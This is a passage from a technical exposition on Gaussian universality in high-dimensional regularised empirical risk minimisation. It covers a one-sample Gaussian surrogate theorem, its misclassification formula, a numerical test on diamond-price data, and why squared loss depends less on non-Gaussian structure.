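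In November 2026, Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, proved a version of this prediction formula for a different class of problems. They replace the n training examples with a single Gaussian vector g of length p, whose covariance is S = E[xxᵀ]. In the scaling used here, their surrogate minimises

(penalty on θ) + (ν/2)·θᵀSθ + κ·gᵀθ/√n − hᵀθ.

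The numbers ν and κ and the vector h come from a system of equations that involves the actual joint distribution of x and y. The surrogate therefore depends on much more than the first two moments of the data, even though its only random input is Gaussian.

Zhang and colleagues prove that these equations have exactly one solution. They also prove that the average of θ̂ and the variance of its predictions agree with those of the surrogate in the limit. For a given fresh x, the prediction xᵀθ̂ is approximately Gaussian over the choice of training set, with an error that vanishes after averaging over x. If α² is the limiting variance of the predictions and Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function, the misclassification rate approaches

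E Φ(−y·mᵀx/α).

This replaces both heuristic steps with proofs for smooth losses of bounded slope, such as logistic loss. The penalty can be strongly convex, with or without corners, or, under extra conditions, the sum of absolute values alone. The main assumption on the data is a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function of an example by a constant times its mean squared gradient. Centred random features satisfy it when ‖W‖ and the slope of the activation are bounded, but random-sign features do not. The theorem leaves out squared loss because its slope is unbounded, and handling that would require further moment estimates.

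In a numerical test, they used logistic regression with a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values to predict whether a diamond costs more than $3,000 from its other attributes, with n = 512 and p = 256. They smoothed the data with Gaussian noise and added pure-noise features. The one-sample surrogate closely matched the measured classification errors. Gaussian mixtures with one component per class did not, and a visible gap remained even with ten. The one-component theory matched simulations on data drawn from the fitted mixture, so the error came from approximating the original data with that mixture.

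### Why squared loss is less sensitive

The effect of adding a single example explains most of these results. With squared loss, the average effect depends only on second moments once the leverage concentrates, but with other losses it generally also depends on the shape of the leave-one-out prediction's distribution.

That shape is Gaussian unless the fitted coefficients give extra weight to a non-Gaussian direction, which happens when that direction helps predict the label. The chi-squared variable h_2(s), the separation between clusters, and Mai and Liao's informative factors are all non-Gaussian and help predict the label. When no non-Gaussian direction helps, other losses can be universal too, as with the random-polynomial labels, targets uncorrelated with the means of equal-covariance clusters, and uninformative non-Gaussian factors.

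The training loss is also more robust than the test error because it is the minimum value of the objective. If the objective has curvature 0.001 along some direction, moving θ̂ one unit in that direction raises the objective by only 0.0005 but can substantially change predictions on fresh data. A small discrepancy between two problems can therefore move the minimiser far while barely changing the minimum. Wen and colleagues give this reason for requiring extra curvature of the loss in their test-error theorem but not in their training-loss theorem. The advantage disappears when the discrepancy changes the minimum itself, as it can for hinge or logistic loss with single-index labels in the quadratic regime.

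Two moments can also fail to determine the result under squared loss when leverage varies substantially between examples. This happens when clusters have unequal covariances, or when features have the form x = a·g, where a is a random scale and g is a Gaussian vector. Mai and Liao cite work by El Karoui (2018) showing that the error of penalised regression then depends on the distribution of a, but not on whether the entries of g are Gaussian. A surrogate that keeps the random scale and replaces only g is therefore accurate, while a single Gaussian with the same covariance is not.

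The surrogate also has to include every covariance that affects the training loss. In the quadratic regime, the linear-plus-noise model μ0·1 + μ1Wᵀz + μ2ξ omits the features' covariance with the quadratic part of the label, so it gives the wrong training loss even for ridge regression.
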